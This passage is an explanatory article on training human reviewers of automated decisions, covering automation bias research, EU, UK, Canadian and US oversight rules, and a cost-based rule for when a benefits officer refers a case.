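# Training human reviewers of AI-assisted decisions: what courses, scenario exercises and documentation rules achieve

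## What reviewers of automated decisions do and how they go wrong

Welfare agencies, hospitals, schools and employers use software that scores people or recommends what to do about them, and many rely on a member of staff, called a reviewer, to catch its mistakes. The reviewer checks the system's output on a case, either before the decision takes effect or soon after, and can accept it, change it or refer the case to another person. Human review works only if reviewers notice wrong outputs, and experiments since the early 1990s have found that people often miss them.

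To prepare reviewers, organisations can teach a course on the system's typical errors or require reviewers to write down their reasons. They can also arrange failure practice, in which learners work with the system, meet its errors and get feedback, or run a scenario exercise, a rehearsed case that unfolds in steps, calls for decisions and referrals, and ends in a debriefing. Whether any of these measures reduces the number of wrong decisions, or only makes reviewers feel more competent, depends a good deal on which mistakes reviewers make and why.

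### A benefits officer and a fraud flag

A benefits officer at a public agency, for example, might review claims flagged by a fraud-detection system. The system compares claims with employers' wage records, flags those that do not match, and recommends stopping payment and reclaiming the money. The officer reads the claimant's file, which may hold payslips, letters and notes of phone calls, and decides whether the flag is right. If she clears a flagged claimant, that is an override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. She also has an authority limit, and must pass on any case that falls outside it. Her agency might let her settle wage disputes but reserve suspected forgery for its investigators. Sending them a forgery case is a referral, which many organisations call escalation.

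Flags like these can be wrong on a large scale. Michigan's Auditor General reviewed 22,000 cases flagged for fraud and found that 93% involved no fraud, according to the Daily Press article *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026; SNAP is the main American food-assistance programme). The audit figure doesn't show what reviewers did with the flags.

The officer can go wrong in more than one way, and the remedies differ. Suppose the system flags a claimant because an employer entered one month's wages twice, and the payslips in the file show the mistake. If the officer confirms the flag anyway, she makes a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation. She needs to learn to read the payslips before she agrees and to take them into account when she decides.

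An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The same file might show that the agency has been using an old address and underpaying the claimant's rent support for a year. The flag concerns wages, so the officer resolves the wage issue and closes the file. The useful skill here is searching every file by a fixed routine, whatever the system has flagged. Training the officer cannot help with claims that never enter her queue, which are a matter for whoever designs it.

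When a reviewer decides a case that should have gone to someone else, the error has less to do with the machine. The officer concludes that a payslip is a forgery and stops the claim herself. Even if she is right, the decision belonged to an investigator. She needed to know the limit of her authority and recognise when the case crossed it, which a lecture on trusting computers too much would not have taught her.

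Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error, commission and omission. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) apply the term only when the person had access to contrary evidence. If the employer's correction has not yet arrived, an officer who confirms the flag makes a mistake, but not because of automation bias. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, which no course will fix.

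They divide the remaining cases into weak automation bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias, in which she sees it and follows the machine anyway. Although the distinction is philosophical, trainers can use it. An officer who does not open the payslips lacks the habit of checking. If she reads them but decides that the system must be right, the problem is a lack of confidence in her own reading, and telling her again to check will not fix that.

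### Rejecting correct outputs

Reviewers also err by distrusting the system. An officer who has seen three bad flags in a row may dismiss the fourth even though it is correct. Two rates measure this failure and the opposite one, accepting wrong outputs, separately. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the wrongful override rate is the share of its right outputs that they change for the worse.

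Some invented figures show why both are necessary. Say 200 flags arrive in a month, 160 of them right and 40 wrong. An officer who corrects 16 of the wrong ones and spoils 8 of the right ones has a catch rate of 40% and a wrongful override rate of 5%, and 32 cases end badly. After a stern course on automation bias she corrects 28 and spoils 32. Her catch rate has climbed to 70%, yet 44 cases now end badly. (The count treats every bad ending as equal. An agency may reasonably think it worse to stop an honest claimant's money than to miss a fraud.)

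Professionals can underuse good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, which is a mistake when both rest on some of the same information. Contextual information, which a human may have and the AI may not, did help them.

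Jovchevski and colleagues note a related pattern called algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err discount it even where it outperforms them. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats over-reliance and under-reliance as opposite forms of the same fault, trust out of proportion to what the system can do. Reviewers can also misjudge their own accuracy. Calibration is the match between how sure reviewers are and how often they are right. An officer who has learned to doubt the system may still not know which of her own decisions are unreliable.

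### An aid that helped and misled the same people

Both kinds of error in automation bias appeared in a 1990s laboratory flight task. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a final report on research for NASA's Ames Research Center. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Each student completed eight runs of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do.

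The aid was wrong on twelve events. It failed to announce six of them, and on the other six it recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. These were seeded errors, which are wrong outputs that someone plants on purpose, knowing the right answer, to train or test people. Skitka told the students that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, and that the other instruments were always accurate, so it was clear that they should follow the gauges when the aid disagreed with them.

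The averages per student came out as follows.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Misses on the 6 events where the aid gave no announcement | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students working without the aid missed almost none of the six events that the aid failed to announce, so the events were easy enough to see. Students with the aid missed about two in five. (Skitka's discussion section reports 65% accuracy on these events, which does not match the mean of 2.44 misses.) The aid's wrong recommendations led to more errors than its missed events did. One student resisted all six wrong recommendations, and 23.1% followed every one.

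Even so, the group with the aid did better overall. Its members gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6 on the twelve seeded ones, where their catch rate works out to 47%. If those rates per event had held steady, the aid would have stopped improving total accuracy once roughly one output in five was wrong, though the rates might have changed, since people may adjust to a worse aid. An agency that compared only total accuracy before and after installing such a system would see an improvement but miss the new errors that came with it.

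The students obeyed the aid even though they underrated it, so blind faith is a poor explanation. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events and gave correct advice about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both.

A general opinion of an aid does not help a reviewer judge whether a particular output is right. Someone who thinks that one recommendation in five is wrong, but does not look at the gauges, still does best by following all of them, because they cannot tell which ones are wrong. When the aid fails to announce something, the reviewer has even less to go on, because nothing appears on the screen to doubt.

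Students who agreed in Skitka's questionnaire that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate also made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought that it often gave bad advice made fewer errors. According to Skitka's text, the students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the table of correlations supports the opposite reading. These results come from 39 students who answered after the task, and having relied on the aid may well have led some of them to say that it let them off-load responsibility.

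It is uncertain how much of the experiment's findings apply to a benefits office. A benefits officer doesn't use a joystick, has far more than ten seconds to respond, and has no instrument in the file that is always right. The students had ten minutes of full practice and no real case at stake. They also had nobody to refer a case to, so the experiment did not test referral.

Experience does not seem to be a reliable defence, however. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 simulation by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter when using a traditional checklist.

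### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) gave the best-known explanation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They reviewed the experiments and argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects of how people distribute attention. Manual work, such as keeping a symbol on a target, needs constant attention, while an automated task that nearly always goes well does not. A person doing both shifts attention to the manual work and looks at the raw instruments less often, or looks without taking in what they show.

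When an aid issues a recommendation, the reviewer relies on it instead of searching for information as she otherwise would. Skipping the search usually does no harm because the aid is usually right, so experience gives her little reason to start searching again.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They also argued that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but the experiments on courses and warnings only partly support this claim.

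The students in Skitka's study, who had to manage a joystick, a map and gauges at once, fit this account fairly well, except that the aid did not significantly improve their tracking. Any attention it freed did not visibly go to that task.

Case review fits this theory less well, because a reviewer often has a single file open and no other task to manage. Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks too, such as reading heart traces and detecting cancer on scans. Romeo and Conti cite the same review for the point that undue trust grows as an output becomes harder to verify. This is probably the more useful version of the theory for the benefits officer. She may accept a flag without checking it if the check would take an afternoon of reconciling wage records rather than a glance at a payslip, even when only the rest of the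 queue competes for her attention.

### Easy checks that reviewers still got wrong

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, came close to testing whether reviewers make errors only because checking is hard. They gave 1,339 working teachers across Greece an easy check. Each teacher reviewed one piece of student work that already carried a grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside it marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so anyone could work out the fair grade.

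The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was. The researchers told a random subset of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an AI grader had. Each teacher then entered a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off in either version.

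With the harsh grade, the average distance was 1.384 points under the human label and 1.584 under the AI label. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics raised the difference to 0.300 points (95% confidence interval 0.104 to 0.496). The abstract uses this adjusted difference when it reports that the distance was 22% larger under the AI label. The raw averages differ by about 14%.

With the lenient grade, the averages were 1.930 and 1.813, and the difference was not statistically significant. The interval for that difference, −0.627 to 0.412, is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. However, a combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

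Under either label, the teachers' grades were on average about halfway from the fair grade to the harsh 5, and at least 60% of the way to the lenient grade, even though the right and wrong answers were already marked. Some of that distance may reflect teachers' own ideas about partial credit, but much of it looks like anchoring, the common tendency to judge closer to a number one has already seen. The AI label made this tendency somewhat stronger, but only when the grade was too harsh.

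Goulas and colleagues found that the label affected harsh grades among teachers under 51, teachers with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological literacy highly. In each case, they found no clear effect among the remaining teachers. They urge caution because some of the intervals overlap, but the pattern gives agencies no reason to expect that reviewers chosen for their computer skills will be less affected by the label.

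The proposed explanation is that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the main result. The teachers answered the questions about competence only after grading, and in both versions they rated the human grader's ability above the AI's. That rating is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

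The harsh version is the closer parallel for the benefits officer, since a false fraud flag also judges someone more harshly than they deserve. Her work still differs considerably from the teachers' task. They answered a survey about a single exercise in return for a €0.50 donation to charity, and their answers did not affect any student's record. Real files are also more ambiguous than a marked checklist, and Goulas and colleagues think that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could either increase or decrease reliance on the machine.

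In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou draws a lesson for training: "It’s not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." She thinks people have to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The experiment included no training, so this remains a hypothesis. The team is now developing a programme for teachers.

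## What laws and official guidance require of reviewers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires firms that build AI systems to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, which is close to requiring them to tell people that AI can be wrong. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they know of no earlier EU provision that mentions a cognitive bias.

Most other rules cover whether the reviewer has had training, whether she may depart from the output, and what records the organisation must keep, but they don't address psychology. Lawmakers have been fairly clear about reviewers' authority, but much less clear about how to tell whether a reviewer is competent.

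### The EU AI Act and its delays

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the benefits example, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The main duties on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The system that produces the officer's fraud flag would probably qualify.

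Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes enabling them to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it in a particular case. The article also contains the duty concerning automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of an agency that deploys an AI system. The agency must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The agency is otherwise free to organise its own staff and resources, so the article does not set the length or content of a course.

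Article 26 requires the agency to keep the system's logs for at least six months. An agency could keep all of these and still have no record of why the officer confirmed a flag. Article 86 gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An agency will find that hard to provide if the reviewer wrote nothing down.

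Article 4 covers AI systems in general and is weaker. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. In July 2026 an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), softened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The recitals, which give the reasons for the law, cite complaints that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

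Mondaq's legal commentary *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) takes the new Article 4 to mean that organisations should document their training programmes but need not certify anyone's competence. It adds that deployers of high-risk systems still have the more specific duties in Article 26.

The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed their application to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear.

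The Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A benefits agency that installs a fraud detector in 2026 and does not change its design could therefore have until August 2030 before Article 26 obliges it to train the officer.

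### When a human counts as involved

Data protection law already restricts some decisions made without real human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* quotes, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. The restriction does not apply to decisions in which a reviewer really takes part.

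Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention training. In 2018, European data protection authorities partly filled this gap with guidelines that require human review to be more than a token gesture and say the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the EU Court of Justice's ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, means that a lender's decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on a machine's score, even when an employee has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an agency could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and have reviewers who all know about automation bias, yet still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The agency alone would usually be responsible for this, because a software company that merely supplies the system has no influence over how the agency processes people's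 data.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy).

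If a reviewer only rubber-stamps decisions, her agency may be breaking the law in the EU unless an exception applies. In Britain the agency can usually continue, provided that it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO told employers that they could choose between meaningful involvement and these safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

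British guidance is more specific than the statute about what makes human involvement meaningful, though much of it predates the new law. The ICO advised organisations to train reviewers and to give them the authority, incentives and support to escalate concerns or override the system. According to a commentary from Chambers, a legal directory, the reviewer must also be able to change the outcome before it takes effect. On that reading, the rules on automated decisions would still apply if an officer looked at a claim only after the payment had stopped.

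According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO's position in 2019 was that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed the cases. Both conditions are necessary. If a system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95% of the time, so a high rate of agreement alone does not show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping decisions.

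The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a consultation draft on 31 March 2026. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO must also write a statutory code that courts will have to take into account, but it will probably not take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

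The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Canada and the United States

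Canada's federal government requires more training for systems with greater potential impact. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, a department completes a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. Level I requires no training, and level II requires only documentation on how the system works. At level III, staff must complete training courses. At level IV, they must repeat the courses periodically, and the department must have a way to verify that they have completed them. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also document the decisions their systems make or support.

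Level IV has the strictest training rule in any of these regimes, but it requires verification only that reviewers completed the training, so an attendance register would be enough.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must provide for human intervention, complete a written impact assessment, and give operators appropriate training, assessment and oversight. People affected should have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular use but must give written reasons. The memorandum does not bind private companies or state governments.

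California's privacy regulations come closest to defining a competent reviewer. They apply to businesses, but not government agencies, that use automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Those businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The duties do not apply if a human is involved, but that person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. Separate California rules on employment discrimination require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

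| Rules | Training | Authority to depart from the output | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Necessary" competence and training, with no set content | Reviewer needs authority, and the system must allow an override | System logs for at least six months |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | None in the article; guidelines expect competence | Guidelines expect power to change the decision | Organisation must be able to show that it complies |
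| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | ICO advice to train reviewers | Advice to give reviewers power to override | Advice to show that reviewers assess cases |
| Canada, federal departments | From none to recurring courses with proof of completion | A human decides at levels III and IV | Departments document decisions |
| US federal agencies, high-impact AI | Training and assessment of operators | Human oversight and intervention | Written impact assessment |
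| California businesses | Reviewer must know how to interpret the output | Power to make or change the decision | Four years of system data, for employers |

### Whether a certificate is enough

None of these texts sets a pass mark. A certificate of attendance is probably enough for Article 4 of the AI Act, because the article requires the organisation to make an effort rather than achieve a particular result.

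Article 26 is harder to satisfy because it lists competence and training separately, which suggests that completing a course does not establish competence. Laux and Ruschemeier argue similarly that, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a provider that never finds out whether its awareness measures worked has not met its obligation. No court has to follow that reading, and the duties are not yet in force.

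To prove human oversight, teams often produce an organisational chart and assume that it is enough, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IAPP's list of better evidence includes a named reviewer, her decision authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This evidence would show an inspector that somebody had the job and the power to do it, but not whether she did it well, since an agency could assemble the same file for an officer who catches one wrong flag in ten.

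A professional licence is another possible proof of a reviewer's competence. Since 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed and competent health professional, to deny insured care as medically unnecessary, whatever an algorithm recommends. A licence is much harder to get than a certificate of attendance, but it shows skill in medicine, not necessarily in reviewing AI output. The radiologists who on average gained nothing from AI predictions were also professionals, and they had difficulty combining those predictions with their own readings.

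### Naming a bias without preventing it

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism of the AI Act is that it requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, although the deployer controls some of the causes. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the research Laux and Ruschemeier cite also attributes the bias to workload, tiredness, training and the working environment.

The European Parliament was more explicit while the law was being drafted. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, it called for "meaningful human oversight based on appropriate training" to overcome automation bias. The recitals of the final Act no longer contain that explanation. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat what remains as a duty to notify. They argue that deployers should share that duty, because Article 26 requires "necessary" competence, a requirement that makes little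 sense when read without Article 14.

They also doubt that anyone could enforce the duty. One bad decision does not prove bias, since the officer might have confirmed the same flag without any machine. Showing a pattern takes many decisions, and re-enacting them as an experiment after the event would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could look at what reviewers had been told and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. (Whether keeping such records also improves decisions is a separate matter.)

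Proving bias also usually requires knowing the right answer, and sometimes there isn't one. In an example from Langer and colleagues, the provider of a hiring system treats a shortlist as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the shortlist fails. A reviewer may still think the shortlist is fair, and discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's formula. With numbers this small, inviting one more woman would have closed the gap.

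The Act mentions the risk of wrongly accepting an output but not the risk of wrongly overriding one. This gives a provider that wants to be safe a reason to nudge reviewers towards rejecting outputs. Wrongful overrides would harm the deployer and the people whose cases they affect.

The Act's vague wording may suit the state of the evidence. Causes differ between systems, and Laux and Ruschemeier accept that a fixed list of measures for every use would miss important context. Enforcement may also be easier than the hiring example suggests where errors are clear-cut. For example, an agency could plant cases in which an employer entered a month's wages twice, then count how many its reviewers catch. These are reasons to leave the choice of measures open, but they do not explain why legislators required no evidence that the chosen measures work.

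### Standards still in preparation

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standard on human oversight should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with it. They say that testing each oversight arrangement by experiment might be the "gold standard", but they expect little support for requiring it everywhere and suggest a cheaper checklist verified by psychologists. The checklist's quality would depend on the research behind it, little of which concerns people who review benefit claims.

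These standards are late, which the Omnibus's recitals cite as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a draft, prEN 18229-1, that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing separate guidance on human oversight, numbered 42105.

ISO and IEC have already published a broader standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on how organisations should manage AI. It requires an organisation to determine what competence its staff need, take action where they lack it, evaluate whether the action worked and keep evidence. Evaluating effectiveness requires more than recording attendance, but the organisation chooses its own method and could use only a satisfaction survey. The standard is voluntary, and certification under it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

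### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that better drafting would help. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, which nobody had checked. The evidence he reviewed suggests that people cannot. As a result, he argues, oversight rules do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm and point to the reviewer as the safeguard, and both vendor and agency can escape responsibility when things go wrong.

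About 20,500 of the Michigan fraud flags that the state's auditor reviewed were false. If trained reviewers had checked every one and caught 70% of the errors, a respectable rate by the standard of the laboratory studies, some 6,100 people would still have been falsely accused. The state could have told them that a trained official had looked at their file. A system with that many errors needs to be replaced, and training its reviewers distracts from doing so.

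Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works before adopting the algorithm. The public could then review that case and approve or reject it.

Under the SCHUFA ruling and the British test of meaningful involvement, an organisation cannot turn an automated decision into a human one by adding a person who always agrees. In principle, this limits how far human review can legitimise automated decisions. But someone has to discover that the reviewer always agrees, and the ICO's finding of inconsistent practice suggests that many organisations have not done so.

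Another reply is that imperfect review can still be worth having. The students in Skitka's experiment caught about half of the aid's planted errors, and a benefits officer who did as well would spare many claimants a wrongful demand. She can also hear a claimant's side, which has value apart from accuracy. This is a good argument for keeping reviewers where the underlying system is sound, but it does not answer Green's argument about systems like Michigan's. It also depends on an agency knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch, which none of the rules in the table requires it to measure.

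## Deciding which cases a reviewer must refer

A reviewer who misses some of a system's errors can still limit the harm by referring the cases she is most likely to get wrong. She must also refer cases she has no authority to decide, even easy ones. An agency can write down most of the limits on her authority in advance. It is much harder to write down which cases are beyond her ability, and experiments suggest that people often can't recognize such cases themselves.

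### Limits that apply however sure the reviewer is

Some limits on an officer's authority apply whatever she thinks of the case. An agency might set a sum above which a senior officer must decide, or reserve a legal power, such as opening a fraud investigation, for certain staff. It might bar officers from cases in which they have a conflict of interest. It might also require a specialist for claims by people it has a special duty to protect, such as children. An officer who is certain that her cousin's claim is honest must still hand it over, partly because the family tie may be what makes her certain.

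Trainers can teach a limit if an officer can tell from the file, or from what she knows herself, whether a case has crossed it. It also helps to state who should receive the case and what should happen in the meantime. The examples below are invented.

| Vague instruction | Wording that an agency can teach |
|---|---|
| Refer large claims | If the disputed sum is over £5,000, send the claim to a senior officer and keep paying until she decides |
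| Refer suspected fraud | If a document looks altered, or the employer's number is not in the register, send the file to an investigator and leave the claim open |
| Avoid conflicts of interest | If you know the claimant outside work, tell your manager and do nothing else on the file |
| Take care with vulnerable people | If the claimant is under 18, or someone else manages their benefits, send the claim to the safeguarding team |

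Some fixed limits still take skill to apply, since an officer cannot refer a forgery that she has not noticed. Others need hardly any teaching because software can enforce them, for example by locking a claim over £5,000 until a senior officer opens it. But the software has no record of the officer's relatives, so she has to refer their claims herself.

An officer who stops a claim over a forged payslip instead of referring it is at fault even if an investigator later confirms the forgery. The claimant lost the chance to answer the evidence, which an investigator might have had to give her. A tribunal may also set the decision aside because the officer had no power to make it, and the agency would then have to start again.

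An officer whose manager looks only at the result may also learn that she can ignore the limit when she is sure. She could be wrong the next time, because an odd-looking payslip may just be a bad photocopy. Anyone who marks practice cases should therefore mark separately whether the outcome was right and whether the reviewer had the authority to decide.

An officer can also fail by not using authority she has. Suppose that under the law the agency "may" recover an overpayment, and the officer decides whether it does. A correct flag shows at most that the agency overpaid the claimant. The officer still has to decide whether to recover the money, for example from someone who has just lost her home, and she doesn't do this if she confirms every flag as a matter of course.

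English administrative law treats this as a failure to exercise discretion, and a court can quash the decision even if a careful officer might have reached the same decision. Better software would not solve the problem, even if every flag were right.

### When a referral is worth its cost

For other limits, the officer has to judge whether a referral is worth a specialist's time. A fact may be missing because an employer hasn't replied, or a payslip may contradict a bank statement. The case may also be unlike those the system was built for, as when a fishing-boat hand is paid a share of the catch but the software was trained on monthly wages. Most files lack something, so an agency that required a referral for every gap would overwhelm its specialists.

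The answer depends on four quantities. Let *q* be the chance that the officer decides the case wrongly and *s* the chance that the specialist would. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong decision and *R* the cost of a referral, including the specialist's time and the claimant's wait. If the officer decides, the expected cost is *q* × *C*. If she refers, it is *R* + *s* × *C*. Referral is therefore cheaper when

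(*q* − *s*) × *C* > *R*.

The difference *q* − *s* is the chance that referral would prevent an error. She should refer when that chance, multiplied by the cost of the error, exceeds the cost of the referral. If a wrong decision costs £2,000 and a referral costs £60, the threshold for *q* − *s* is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%.

Suppose a wrong decision costs £2,000 and a referral costs £60. The officer has a 10% chance of getting a claim with conflicting payslips wrong, and an investigator who can demand the employer's records has a 4% chance. Referral would reduce the chance of error by 6 percentage points, which is worth £120, so the officer should refer the claim. If the employer has closed and the records are gone, the investigator's chance of error might be 9%. Referral would then be worth only £20, and the officer should decide the case herself.

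She is equally unsure in both cases, so an instruction to refer whenever in doubt would have her refer both. The decision to refer should depend on whether the specialist has something she lacks, such as better evidence or more skill.

The threshold for referral falls as the cost of an error rises. For a £20,000 error it is 0.3%, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.2% chance of error from a 0.4% chance. This is a good argument for referring every case above a fixed sum, because the agency then does the calculation once and officers don't have to estimate such small probabilities.

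The agency should also decide how much weight to give the harm from each kind of error and from referral itself. Wrongly stopping an honest claimant's money may do far more harm than paying a dishonest one for another month. If so, reviewers should have to refer a case at a lower level of doubt when they would otherwise confirm a flag than when they would clear it. The harm from a referral also changes, since each one lengthens the specialists' queue.

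Now suppose the officer underestimates her chance of error. Each of her 100 claims has an 8% chance of containing an error that referral would prevent, but she estimates the chance at 2%. Because 2% is below the threshold, she follows the rule and keeps them all. This results in eight preventable errors, which cost £16,000. Referring every claim would have cost £6,000, or £10,000 less.

If her estimate is always half the true figure, she refers only when the true chance is above 6%, and wrongly keeps every case between 3% and 6%. An agency that knew this could tell her to refer whenever her estimate is above 1.5%. Setting the threshold too low is also safer than setting it too high, because a needless referral wastes at most £60, provided the specialist is no worse than she is. But no threshold will help an officer who is more confident when she is wrong than when she is right.

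### People who followed a referral rule and gained little

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, found roughly this problem when they taught people a simple rule for delegating work: answer if certain and delegate if uncertain. Participants had to say which of ten categories, such as a breed of dog, a photograph belonged to, or hand it to an image-recognition system. The two main experiments had 902 participants in all.

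People who learned the rule applied it consistently and showed little reluctance to use the AI, but their results improved only slightly because they misjudged which photographs they could classify. Delegation worked much better when the AI passed photographs to people. The combination then beat the AI working alone, even if the people were not especially good at the task.

This is the closest evidence on teaching a referral rule, but the task differed from a benefits officer's work. Participants sorted pictures of animals and household objects, and they delegated to a machine rather than to a senior colleague. In the main experiments they got no feedback on their answers, whereas an officer could find out what happened to the cases she referred. Their rule also ignored costs, so the experiments do not show how people would manage with a threshold such as 3%.

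There is little reason to expect professional experience to solve the problem. Fügener and colleagues cite earlier research in which training barely improved people's knowledge of their own abilities, and other research suggesting that experts can be worse than novices at judging their own abilities.

A reviewer also needs a realistic view of the system, and people seem slow to form one. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, prescribes. Those who were more confident that the AI would be right delegated more, but their knowledge of AI had no reliable effect on how much they delegated.

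The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) cites a study in which people who knew more about AI did delegate in line with their own assessments. The two results are compatible, since people can delegate in line with an assessment that is wrong.

### Noticing a case the system was not built for

Reviewers should find it easier to spot an unusual case than to recognize gaps in their own knowledge, because the unusual details are in the file. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested online workers on three sets of cases, with 1,296 people for each set. In two sets, participants judged whether a defendant would break the law or the terms of release, and in the third they judged a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged ten cases similar to the model's training data and ten that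 differed from it, such as defendants younger than any in that data.

The model was less accurate on unfamiliar cases. In one of the defendant sets, its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 55.0%. People in that set also agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the case was unfamiliar, which suggests they sensed the model was less reliable on those cases.

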